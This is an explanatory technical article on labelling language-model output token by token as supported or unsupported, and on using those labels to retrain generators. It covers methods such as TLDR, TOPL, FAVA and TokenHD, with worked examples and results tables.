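# Labelling generated text as supported or unsupported, token by token, and training the generator on the labels

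## What a discriminator's labels are and how they reach the generator

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. Most of the text is fluent, but some of it is false. One family of methods for reducing these errors adds a discriminator, a checker that labels which parts of the finished text are supported by evidence and which are not. Developers then use the labels to correct or retrain the generator, the model that wrote the text. The discriminator may be a person, a second language model, the generator itself under a different prompt, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the generator's internal activations.

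Errors remain common in products that people use every day. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, that 13.9% of the answers seven AI platforms gave to questions about how to vote, in an October 2026 sample, were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions in the analysis, the platforms cited about ten sources per answer, so having sources did not prevent the mistakes. Such an answer can also be wrong about one date and right about everything else, which is why it is labelled in small pieces.

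### Tokens, spans and claims

A token is the smallest unit that a language model reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A span is a run of consecutive tokens. A claim, which some researchers call an atomic fact, is a unit of meaning. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest stretch of text that makes a factual assertion and that someone could check on its own. A label is the discriminator's verdict that one of these units, or a whole sentence, is supported, unsupported or neither.

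Suppose a source text contains the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London in December 1815 and married William King in 1835." A generator given this text writes, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1816 and married William King in 1835." The generator's sentence has fourteen words. Real models would split some of them further, but for simplicity we can treat each word as one token.

The sentence claims that Lovelace was born in London, that she was born in 1816, and that she married William King in 1835. The source supports the claims about London and the marriage but contradicts the birth year. To turn these three verdicts into fourteen token labels, Li and colleagues give −1 to the smallest set of tokens responsible for an error, +1 to the tokens of supported claims, and 0 to everything else, including harmless words that occur only inside a wrong claim. The table compares their rule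 with a single verdict on the whole sentence.

| Words | Label, token by token | Label, one verdict for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London | +1 (supported) | −1 |
| in | 0 (only in the wrong claim, but harmless) | −1 |
| 1816 | −1 (unsupported) | −1 |
| and | 0 (in no claim) | −1 |
| married William King in 1835 | +1 (supported) | −1 |

The token rule labels one word unsupported, eleven supported and two neutral. The sentence rule labels all fourteen unsupported, so a generator trained on its labels is discouraged from writing "London" as much as "1816". Labelling whole claims would fall in between, because the wrong claim includes the words "Ada Lovelace was born in" as well as the year, and all of them would be labelled unsupported.

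Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, proposed token-by-token labelling as a separate task for machine translation and summarisation. They counted a span as hallucinated if the source text did not support it, but accepted paraphrases and plain inferences. Three bilingual annotators marked the faulty words in translations from Chinese. Their agreement on Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.67 for whole-sentence verdicts and about 0.56 for which words were at fault, so even careful human labels are imprecise. Some errors are also hard to locate in the text. When a model turns "this is not a book" into "this is a book", the fault is a missing word, so there is no token to label. Zhou and colleagues put the label on "this is".

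### Supported by a source, or true

A label records whether the source supports a token, not whether the token is true. If the generator had correctly added that Lovelace's father was the poet Byron, a discriminator that saw only the source sentence would have had to label the addition unsupported, because the sentence doesn't mention her father. If the source had misprinted the year as 1816, the generator's "1816" would count as supported even though it was wrong.

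Researchers call agreement with a given text faithfulness, and agreement with the world factuality. The word "hallucination" covers failures of both. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning changed from output with no grounding in the input to any fluent statement that is factually wrong, often judged by an unstated standard of what the world is like. Researchers also classify hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "1816" does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that nobody could verify from the source, as the remark about Byron would, though the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such additions are often accurate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between these two sets of terms as a sign that the field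 is still settling its definitions.

The distinction determines what the generator learns. Faithfulness labels train it to keep to the document, which suits a tool that summarises contracts or medical notes. They also penalise true statements from outside the document. A chatbot answering a general question may have no document, in which case the discriminator has to get evidence from a web search or another model. "Supported" then means that this evidence backs the claim. The label approximates truth, and it is only as reliable as the search results or the other model.

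### The loop from text to label and back

Whatever the evidence, the work goes round in four steps.

1. The generator writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator checks them, typically by splitting each answer into claims and comparing every claim with the evidence.
3. A program projects the verdicts onto tokens, since the verdicts concern claims while training acts on tokens.
4. The labels go back to the generator as feedback.

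Projection can fail because a language model asked to quote the faulty words may paraphrase them or quote slightly too much, so that the quotation matches nothing in the answer. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) has a model revise each quotation until it matches an exact span of the text, then labels every token that overlaps the span. A discriminator that scores tokens directly doesn't need this step, but somebody must first produce token labels to train it on.

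The feedback in the last step takes four forms.

- Developers can write the labels into the training text, so that the generator learns by imitation to produce them along with its answers.
- They can use the labels as a filter on the loss: the generator imitates the supported parts of a text and skips the rest. Zhou and colleagues did this in translation, where most of the faulty training sentences were only partly wrong and the remainder was still worth learning from.
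- They can turn the labels into a reward, which makes supported words more likely and unsupported words less likely.
- They can hand the labels back in a prompt and ask the generator to correct itself. This repairs one answer and leaves the model's weights as they were.

### How a label changes the generator's weights

Imitation, filtering and reward are all part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. A label on part of an answer can be used in the training calculations for all three.

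Supervised fine-tuning minimises the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any source text, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The generator, with weights $\theta$, gives that token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The loss is small when the generator gives the training text high probability. In ordinary training $m_t$ is always 1, but a filter sets it to 0 wherever the token is labelled unsupported. With the Lovelace sentence as training text and $m_8 = 0$, the generator would be trained on the other thirteen words but would not learn that 1816 is wrong or that 1815 is right.

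In reinforcement learning the generator, which researchers in that field call the policy, learns from answers it has written itself. The update follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. The update makes the token more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude produces a stronger update. Practical versions clip the update so that one batch of answers cannot change a token's probability very much, and many add a penalty for differing from the starting model.

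The advantages have to come from somewhere. In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the generator writes a group of $K$ answers to the same prompt, each answer $i$ receives one reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. Say the generator writes eight answers about Lovelace. Four give the year as 1815 and get a reward of 1, and four give it as 1816 and get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. All fourteen words of the wrong sentence get −1, and the one wrong word accounts for a fourteenth of the total penalty. The share can be smaller in longer answers. Li and colleagues found an average of 2.77% wrong tokens in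 one set of financial answers.

How much damage this does depends on the rest of the group. If the correct answers match the wrong ones word for word apart from the year, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in" gets +1 four times and −1 four times in the same context, and these cancel. But the words about the marriage follow "1816" in the wrong answers and "1815" in the correct ones. These are different contexts for the generator, so the penalty on a true statement remains. Long answers to open questions rarely share their wording, so the cancelling is rough at best. If all eight answers contain a mistake, all eight rewards are 0 and no answer differs from the average, so the generator gets no signal about which words were wrong, whereas token labels would still provide one.

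Preference fine-tuning works from pairs of answers, a better and a worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without fitting a separate reward model and without having the generator write new answers during training. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

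The better answer is $y_w$ and the worse is $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before this training, so $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer $y$ has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the generator close to the reference model. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, and the pairs that the generator still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on training. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while the better answer itself becomes less likely, provided the worse one drops faster. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, a preference between whole answers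 acts on every token in them, right or wrong, much as a GRPO reward does.

### Measuring the discriminator

Training passes the discriminator's mistakes on to the generator, so researchers measure the discriminator separately, against labels they trust. In Min and colleagues' set-up, the discriminator gives each token a score between 0 and 1 and flags the token if its score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. If the discriminator flags "in 1816" in the Lovelace sentence, its recall is 1 and its precision is one half. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, combines the two and is about 0.67 here. Accuracy is of little use when errors are rare, because a discriminator that never flags anything is still right about thirteen of the fourteen words in that sentence.

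Precision and recall both change with the threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong token scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A discriminator with a high AUC can still produce poor labels. For example, if it gives "London" its highest score, "1816" the next highest, and everything else less, the AUC is 12/13, or about 0.92, but any threshold low enough to flag "1816", which is wrong, also flags "London", which is right. The problem grows with the length of the text. If three tokens in a hundred are wrong, a discriminator that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 10% of the others is right in only about one flag out of five. If each flag becomes a penalty, about four out of five penalties fall on correct tokens.

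## TLDR and TOPL: labels made by corrupting correct text

Labelling tokens by hand is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a program corrupt correct text and label the tokens it changed as wrong. For example, if the program changes the year in "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815" to 1816, it can label "1816" as wrong and the other words as right without checking any evidence. A developer can make millions of labels this way, but the program's errors may differ from a generator's own mistakes.

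### From translations to image captions

To train their discriminator, Zhou and colleagues, whose translation filter appeared above, masked up to 60% of the words in a correct translation and replaced some others at random. They then gave the result to BART, a language model trained to restore damaged sentences. They did not give BART the source sentence, so it filled the gaps with fluent guesses. Next they computed the edit distance between BART's version and the original translation, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Any word in BART's version that had to be deleted or replaced was labelled "hallucinated". This rule can mislabel a harmless synonym, but Zhou and colleagues found the labels good enough to train on. On human-annotated translations, the discriminator reached an F1 of 0.66 for a standard translation system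 and 0.42 for a stronger one that made fewer errors.

They used the labels to train a translation model for Chinese patents, a field with little training data. One model translated patents that had no existing translation, and a second model learned from those translations while skipping the loss on flagged words. The second model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 20.3, compared with 19.3 without the filter and 19.9 with a filter that dropped whole sentences. The share of hallucinated words fell from 10.0% to 6.4%, although this was measured with the same discriminator that flagged the words to skip. Deleting the flagged words from the training text worked less well, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences.

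By 2024 language models could write more varied errors on request. Mishra, Asai and colleagues built a dataset called FAVA for *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). They started with about 35,000 passages, most of them Wikipedia text that ChatGPT had rewritten in other forms, such as blog posts, speeches and news reports. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted six types of error, one type at a time, and tagged each change: a wrong name or number, a wrong relation between two things, a sentence that contradicts the source, an invented entity, an opinion, or a statement that nobody could verify. In a passage about an arcade game, for example, the models changed "Multiplayer" to "Singleplayer", made up an award, and added the opinion that the game is a masterpiece. A discriminator trained on FAVA therefore learns to flag opinions as well as falsehoods. Mishra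 and colleagues used the data to train a model that finds and corrects errors in other models' answers.

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, applied the idea to models that describe images. A text-only Llama model made one of eight types of small change to a correct caption, such as turning one duck into four or moving an object from left to right. A second prompt checked that the new caption differed in meaning, and a program labelled the tokens that had changed. Fu and colleagues then replaced a vision-language model's output layer with a small one that scores each token as good or bad, and trained the model on the labels. Their better version got 98.9% of tokens right, but over 95% of the tokens were good. Its average precision on the bad tokens, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was only 46%. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, scored 20%.

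The labels were still useful as feedback in a prompt. When shown which words were suspect, GPT-4V revised 21 of 25 captions that the discriminator had flagged, and human judges found 12 of the revisions better and 2 worse. Without the word labels, it revised 15, of which 2 were better and 2 worse.

When Fu and colleagues put the original output layer back, the changes the model had undergone while learning to label helped it answer some questions better. With those changes applied at quarter strength, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision rose from 55.0 to 67.5 on a counting test, and a smaller model, PaliGemma-3B, rose from 69.2 to 71.7. At full strength, PaliGemma fell to 12.5 on counting and from 78.3 to 2.1 on spatial relations. The rate of bad tokens in PaliGemma's captions also dropped, from 4.4% to 0.2% at quarter strength, but the researchers measured that rate using TLDR, whose labels the model had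 been trained on, so the question-answering scores are better evidence.

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training promoting good tokens and suppressing bad ones. This can't be quite right as it stands, because the labelling loss contains the probability the model assigns to a token being good after reading it, not the probability that the model would write it. The loss must therefore change what the model writes in some less direct way.

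### How TOPL trains a generator to classify

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the side effect and turns it into a training method, TOPL. Two of the researchers had worked on TLDR. TOPL is "off-policy" because the generator trains on text it did not write, in this case the corrupted passages from FAVA.

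The model reads a document and then a corrupted summary of it. Each summary token $t_k$ has a label $z_k$, which is 0 if the token belongs to an inserted error and 1 otherwise. A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, the hidden state. TOPL attaches a small yes/no head to one of the intermediate layers. The head turns the hidden state of token $t_k$ into $p_k$, the estimated probability that the token is correct given the document and the summary so far. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the summary:

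$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[z_k\log p_k + (1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

If the head gives "1816" an 80% chance of being correct, that token contributes $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6. At 10%, it contributes about 0.1.

The training changes the model through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

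Here $s$ is a fixed scale, $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. TOPL uses $r = 4$, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns it learns 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, Huang and colleagues discard the head, add $s\,BA$ permanently to $W$, and generate text with the model's original output layer. The finished generator is the same size as before and needs no separate discriminator.

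Huang and colleagues moved a window of trainable layers up through the model and found the largest gains in the middle. Adding the early layers helped further, but adding the last ones did little or made results worse. They suggest that the last layers are closely tied to choosing words, so training them to classify disrupts writing. That would also fit PaliGemma's collapse at full strength, since TLDR trains every layer. In the main experiments, TOPL trained the first 30 of 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, the first 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and the first 28 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.

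### TOPL against other uses of the same labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to new material by having each model summarise up to 300 documents from each of 11 datasets it had not trained on. MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, scored every summary sentence from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it.

The TOPL researchers compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a token-level variant of DPO, and a text version of TLDR. They also built SOPL, a version of TOPL that classifies the whole summary as corrupted or intact.

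The remaining baseline is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, invented to stop models from repeating themselves. For a token $c$ that the model should avoid, they add the following loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Welleck and colleagues applied unlikelihood training to words that had already appeared in the text. With token labels, it can apply to unsupported words instead. The filter described earlier would skip "1816", whereas unlikelihood training makes "1816" less likely. This acts directly on what the model writes, but it can have little effect when the errors are artificial. The gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, equals that probability. If the generator gave the inserted error a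 0.1% chance, the gradient is only 0.001 and the model learns almost nothing from the error. TOPL's loss avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how likely the generator was to make the error.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| TLDR | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
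| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| SOPL (one label per summary) | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Token-level DPO | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 |

TOPL has the best average, but its lead is clear only on Qwen. On Gemma it beats TLDR by 0.007, within the margins Huang and colleagues report for the two methods. On Llama, unlikelihood training is slightly ahead. On held-out passages from FAVA itself, four other methods beat TOPL on Gemma.

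The comparison with SOPL is the most informative about token labels, because both methods learn by classifying the same kind of corrupted text. It is best controlled on Llama, where both methods also trained the same layers at the same learning rate. TOPL leads by 0.048 there, the widest gap between them on any of the three models.

MiniCheck measures support, so a summary can score well while leaving out most of what matters. Huang and colleagues compared sentence counts to check whether TOPL simply produced shorter summaries. Its summaries were often shorter than those from supervised fine-tuning on Qwen and Llama, but slightly longer on Gemma, where TOPL still scored higher. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, though sentence counts don't measure whether the summaries kept the important points.

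Huang and colleagues also ran a translation experiment with a different source of labels, training Qwen3-8B on word-by-word quality annotations for four language pairs and testing it on a separate set of translations. TOPL scored 0.930 on XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.923 for TLDR, 0.919 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.897 for unlikelihood training. TOPL therefore doesn't seem to depend on FAVA's particular errors or on summarisation.

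### Why classifying might improve writing

Huang and colleagues' explanation starts from the form of the LoRA update. Written out for a hidden state $h$, the adapted layer computes

$$W'h = Wh + s\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i^\top h)$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ is a column of $B$. The product $a_i^\top h$ is a number that measures how strongly the hidden state matches the pattern $a_i$. The layer then adds the direction $b_i$ in proportion to that number. Researchers who steer language models do something similar by hand: they find a direction in the hidden states that goes with some behaviour, and add it while the model is running. On this account $A$ learns to detect whether the current token looks factual, and $B$ learns which way to push the model in response.

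They tested the two halves separately. To test $A$, they projected the hidden states of good and bad tokens onto its rows and measured how well the projections separated the two groups. On Qwen3-8B, the average AUC was 0.75 for TOPL, 0.63 for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and 0.61 for SOPL. To test $B$, they passed the average difference between good and bad tokens through it and added the result to the hidden states at various strengths. Pushing towards "good" made the summaries more factual up to a point, then worse, and pushing towards "bad" made them less factual. The effect was much weaker with supervised fine-tuning.

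The second test is more convincing because it involves changing the model and observing the effect. However, SOPL and DPO also produced clear steering directions, so $B$ can't explain why TOPL did better than they did. $A$ is the remaining candidate, but TOPL trains the model to separate good tokens from bad ones, so it's unsurprising that $A$ separates them. The methods with higher AUCs also wrote more factual summaries, but this compares only four methods on one model, and three of the AUCs are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues don't claim a causal link.

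### When the labels are random

In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the FAVA labels with random ones, about half good and half bad. Llama and Gemma did much worse than with the real labels, as expected, but Qwen3-8B still improved on the original model, which is the hardest result to explain on this account.

Random labels contain no information about which tokens are factual, so $A$ can't have learned to detect factual tokens from them, and $B$ can't have learned a direction towards factual writing. Some of the gain on Qwen must therefore come from something else. This is a problem because TOPL has its clearest lead on Qwen, which is also the only model in the translation experiment and the comparison of AUCs. The results on Llama and Gemma are better evidence that the labels matter, but TOPL performs only about as well as its best competitor on those models.

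Other experiments with Qwen fit the explanation better. Changing the ratio of good to bad tokens made little difference, but training on good tokens alone worked noticeably worse than training on a similar number of mixed tokens. A model trained only on good tokens can reach a low loss by labelling every token "good", without learning to tell good from bad.

Huang and colleagues point to earlier work on Qwen models by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. That work used reinforcement learning on mathematics. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test, MATH-500, by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. The resemblance is striking, but the explanations don't transfer easily:

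- The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the gains to the clipping step in GRPO, which can strengthen habits the model already has even when the reward is uninformative. TOPL's loss has no clipping step.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data, and finds that only correct rewards help reliably on a clean test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that the training prompts the model to retrieve stored answers. A stored answer is less use in TOPL's test, where MiniCheck compares each summary with the document.
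- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats gains from random rewards as a sign of ability that the model already has. This could apply to TOPL if Qwen can already write more faithful summaries than it usually does, and almost any training on documents and summaries brings that out.

The last of these seems the most plausible for TOPL, but nobody has settled this even for mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A useful check for TOPL would be to repeat the tests of $A$ and $B$ on the Qwen model trained with random labels. If pushing along $B$ still made its summaries more factual, the steering account would need rethinking.

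### Artificial errors and real ones

Even with correct labels, a model trained on inserted errors may not learn to recognize the generator's errors if the two kinds differ. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained discriminators on two kinds of artificial error, one made by swapping names, numbers and pronouns and the other by taking a paraphrasing model's less likely outputs. The discriminators were over 90% accurate on new errors of the same kind. Their accuracy fell to about 75% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and to between 51% and 54% on XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

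This happened because swapping one name for another produces few of the errors that models trained on XSum tend to make, which are adding new information and combining distant parts of an article incorrectly. The best discriminator, trained on just 2,000 real summaries that people had marked word by word, reached 79% on XSum. A discriminator trained on the same summaries with one label each reached 66%, so marking individual words helped too. When Goyal and Durrett used the better discriminator to mask unsupported words in a summariser's training data, human ratings of the summariser's factual accuracy rose from 37 to 47 out of 100. But the same discriminator got only 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so real errors from one source don't cover every case either.

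FAVA's errors are more varied than simple swaps, but their proportions are still unrealistic. Wrong relations make up 20% of the inserted errors, but under 5% of the errors that annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Wrong names and numbers are 21% of FAVA's errors, but roughly half of the real ones. People rated 50 of the corrupted passages for whether the errors were realistic and varied. The average was 1.36 out of 2, where 1 means that at least half of a passage's errors met the standard. Mishra and colleagues inserted the errors one type at a time, because the average was only 0.9 when they asked for all of them at once.

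Errors are also far more common in FAVA than in most real answers. In TOPL's training data, 32.8% of the tokens are bad, compared with the 2.77% that Li and colleagues found in financial answers. A discriminator trained on such data could easily flag too much when checking real text. TOPL avoids this problem by discarding the head, and the ratio made little difference to Qwen's summaries. The kinds of error could matter more, because they determine which distinctions the model learns.

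Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from artificial errors carries over to real ones. TLDR was trained only on artificial errors, but when people checked its labels on 100 images with captions from three other models, it had missed errors in only about 9% to 11% of sentences. The models also wrote TOPL's summaries themselves, so its gains on Llama and Gemma can't come merely from recognising the way FAVA corrupts text. Still, Goyal and Durrett's results are a good reason to train on mistakes that models actually make, as the discriminators TokenHD and Hallucination Self-Play do.

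## TokenHD and Hallucination Self-Play: training a discriminator to find the wrong words

A discriminator can learn from a model's real mistakes only if somebody has found them first. RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) is one of the few datasets in which people have marked such mistakes span by span. Each entry contains source material, an answer that a language model wrote from it, and labels on the spans that the source doesn't support. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described businesses from structured records (data-to-text).

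*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these records, for a restaurant in Santa Barbara. The restaurant is closed on Mondays and open from 5 pm to 9 or 10 pm on other days. Llama-2-7B wrote that its hours were "Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00". Mistral-7B also wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, but until midnight. The annotators marked the claim in both answers. Both models had given the same hours for every day of the week, a mistake that a program swapping names and numbers would rarely produce.

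### How TokenHD makes its labels

TokenHD, which Min and colleagues released in May 2026, also learns from real mistakes but replaces the human annotators with language models. It deals mainly with mathematics, so its labels mark wrong calculations and invalid steps instead of conflicts with a document. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, writes two solutions to each problem. The labelling then goes as follows.

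1. A critic, which is a language model prompted to check the work, reads the problem and the solution and copies out every fragment it considers wrong.
2. A program matches each fragment to an exact span of the solution, with up to three rounds of rewriting by o4-mini.
3. The tokens in these spans get a 1 and the rest get a 0. The same critic checks the solution several times, and the average of its labels gives each token a score between 0 and 1.
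4. Four critics do this independently, and a weighted sum combines their scores.
5. A smaller model learns to predict the combined scores.

Without the second step, many of the labels would be lost. Before the rewriting, only 27% of the fragments from the smallest critic, R1-Qwen3-8B, matched the solution word for word, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1. The mismatches were mostly in the formatting of formulas and paragraph breaks. After the rewriting, an average of 98% of fragments matched across the critics.

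The combined score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\bar a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $\bar a_i^{(k)}$ is the average label from critic $k$. Min and colleagues choose the weights $w_k$ that bring the sum closest to labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small set of solutions. About 60% of the weight goes to o4-mini, about 30% to GPT-4.1, and nearly all the rest to QwQ-32B. Suppose that o4-mini flags a wrong token in every check and the other three critics always miss it. A plain average would give the token 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the error would be lost. The weighted score is 0.6. Weighting raised the F1 of the four critics' combined labels from 60.2% to 78.2%. A weighted pair of just o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reached 78.8%, so the two weakest critics added nothing to the quality of the labels.

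A filter then removes solutions that have a wrong final answer but no errors flagged by the critics, and solutions in which no token scores at least 0.5. About 49,000 examples remain, including a small number of correct solutions that the researchers added back for balance.

### Four ways to point at a word

TokenHD needs its rewriting step because a model that generates text has no built-in way to mark a word in its input. It can only write something that a program then has to interpret. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, January 2026) compares the formats researchers use to mark words this way. The table applies them to the earlier sentence about Ada Lovelace, in which the year 1816 is wrong.

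| Format | What the discriminator writes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inline tags | The whole sentence again, with a marker on each side of "1816" | Long output, and the model may alter the text as it copies |
| One tag per token | Fourteen tags, with only the eighth marked "wrong" | Did worse than inline tags in earlier work |
| Quoted span | "1816" | The quotation may match nothing, or match in several places |
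| Indices | Characters 36 to 39 | Models count badly |

The weakness of inline tags is a particular problem when the task is to find errors, because models tend to correct a text as they copy it, including its factual mistakes. If a discriminator changes an incorrect 1816 to 1815, it removes the word it should have flagged.

Semin and colleagues tested every format in the table except one tag per token. When Llama-3.3-70B marked the names of people, places and organisations, it scored an F1 of 82.8% with inline tags, 81.7% with quotations and 27.7% with indices. Printing each word's position before it in the input raised the score for indices to 70.0%. Quotations scored only 48.5% when the same phrase occurred several times, but 86.5% once the model also specified which occurrence to mark. Inline tags were the most dependable overall, though none of the four tasks was hallucination detection.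 The closest was finding errors in translations, where even the strongest model scored only 14.2% with tags, so the format was hardly the main difficulty there.

Semin and colleagues also propose LogitMatch to prevent misquotation. While the model writes a quotation, a program blocks every token that would not continue some stretch of the input, so the quotation has to match. This would make TokenHD's rewriting step unnecessary for critics that run locally. Developers can't use it with models they reach only through a company's interface, unless the company allows that much control over token selection.

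### A small model that scores every token

TokenHD uses quotations only to make the training labels. The finished discriminator is a Qwen3 model with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and it attaches a score $s_i$ to each token of the solution directly, so it copies nothing and writes no reasoning. Since most tokens are right even in a bad solution, its training loss gives extra weight to the wrong ones:

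$$\ell_i = -\big[\,q\,a_i\log s_i + (1-q)(1-a_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the share of tokens that the critics label as correct. If 3% of the tokens are wrong, each wrong token counts about 32 times as much as a correct one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

Min and colleagues report the F1 score on solutions that contain errors, without separate figures for precision and recall. For fully correct solutions they report the share of tokens that the discriminator leaves unflagged. These are the results on Math-500, a standard set of competition problems:

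| Discriminator | F1 on faulty solutions (%) | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4 | 99.9 |

The smallest TokenHD model, with 0.6B parameters, beats three of the four critics used to train it. On Math-500, the 8B model's F1 is only one point higher than the 0.6B model's, although Min and colleagues say that performance grows consistently with size. The benefit of size is clearer in false alarms, as the 0.6B model flags about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions and the 8B model about 1%. The 8B model also has a higher AUC than o4-mini (0.89 versus 0.85), even though o4-mini has the better F1. AUC favours TokenHD because TokenHD gives graded scores, while o4-mini gives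 only yes-or-no labels.

The reference labels in these tests come from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those two models. Human raters, with help from another language model, rated a sample of the labels for mathematics and science at an average of 4.63 out of 5, so the labels are unlikely to be badly wrong.

TokenHD generalized well to physics, general science and financial questions, where the 8B model's F1 stayed around 65%. It did less well on code, scoring 49% and 41% on two tests, until Min and colleagues added code to the training data, which raised the scores to 74% and 70%. It also did worse on text from some generators. On mathematics written by Gemini-2.0-Flash, F1 was only 41%, and training on a mixture that included Gemini's solutions raised it by just one point, but the discriminator did well on solutions from Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

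Min and colleagues used the scores to improve answers in two ways, but not to train a generator. For Math-500 problems that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, they sampled ten new solutions and used TokenHD's scores to choose one. The chosen solution was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote, and 56.4% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the ten. Oddly, the best rule was to pick the solution whose least suspicious token had the lowest score. That token is by definition not where the error is, so the scores probably also reflect the solution as a whole.

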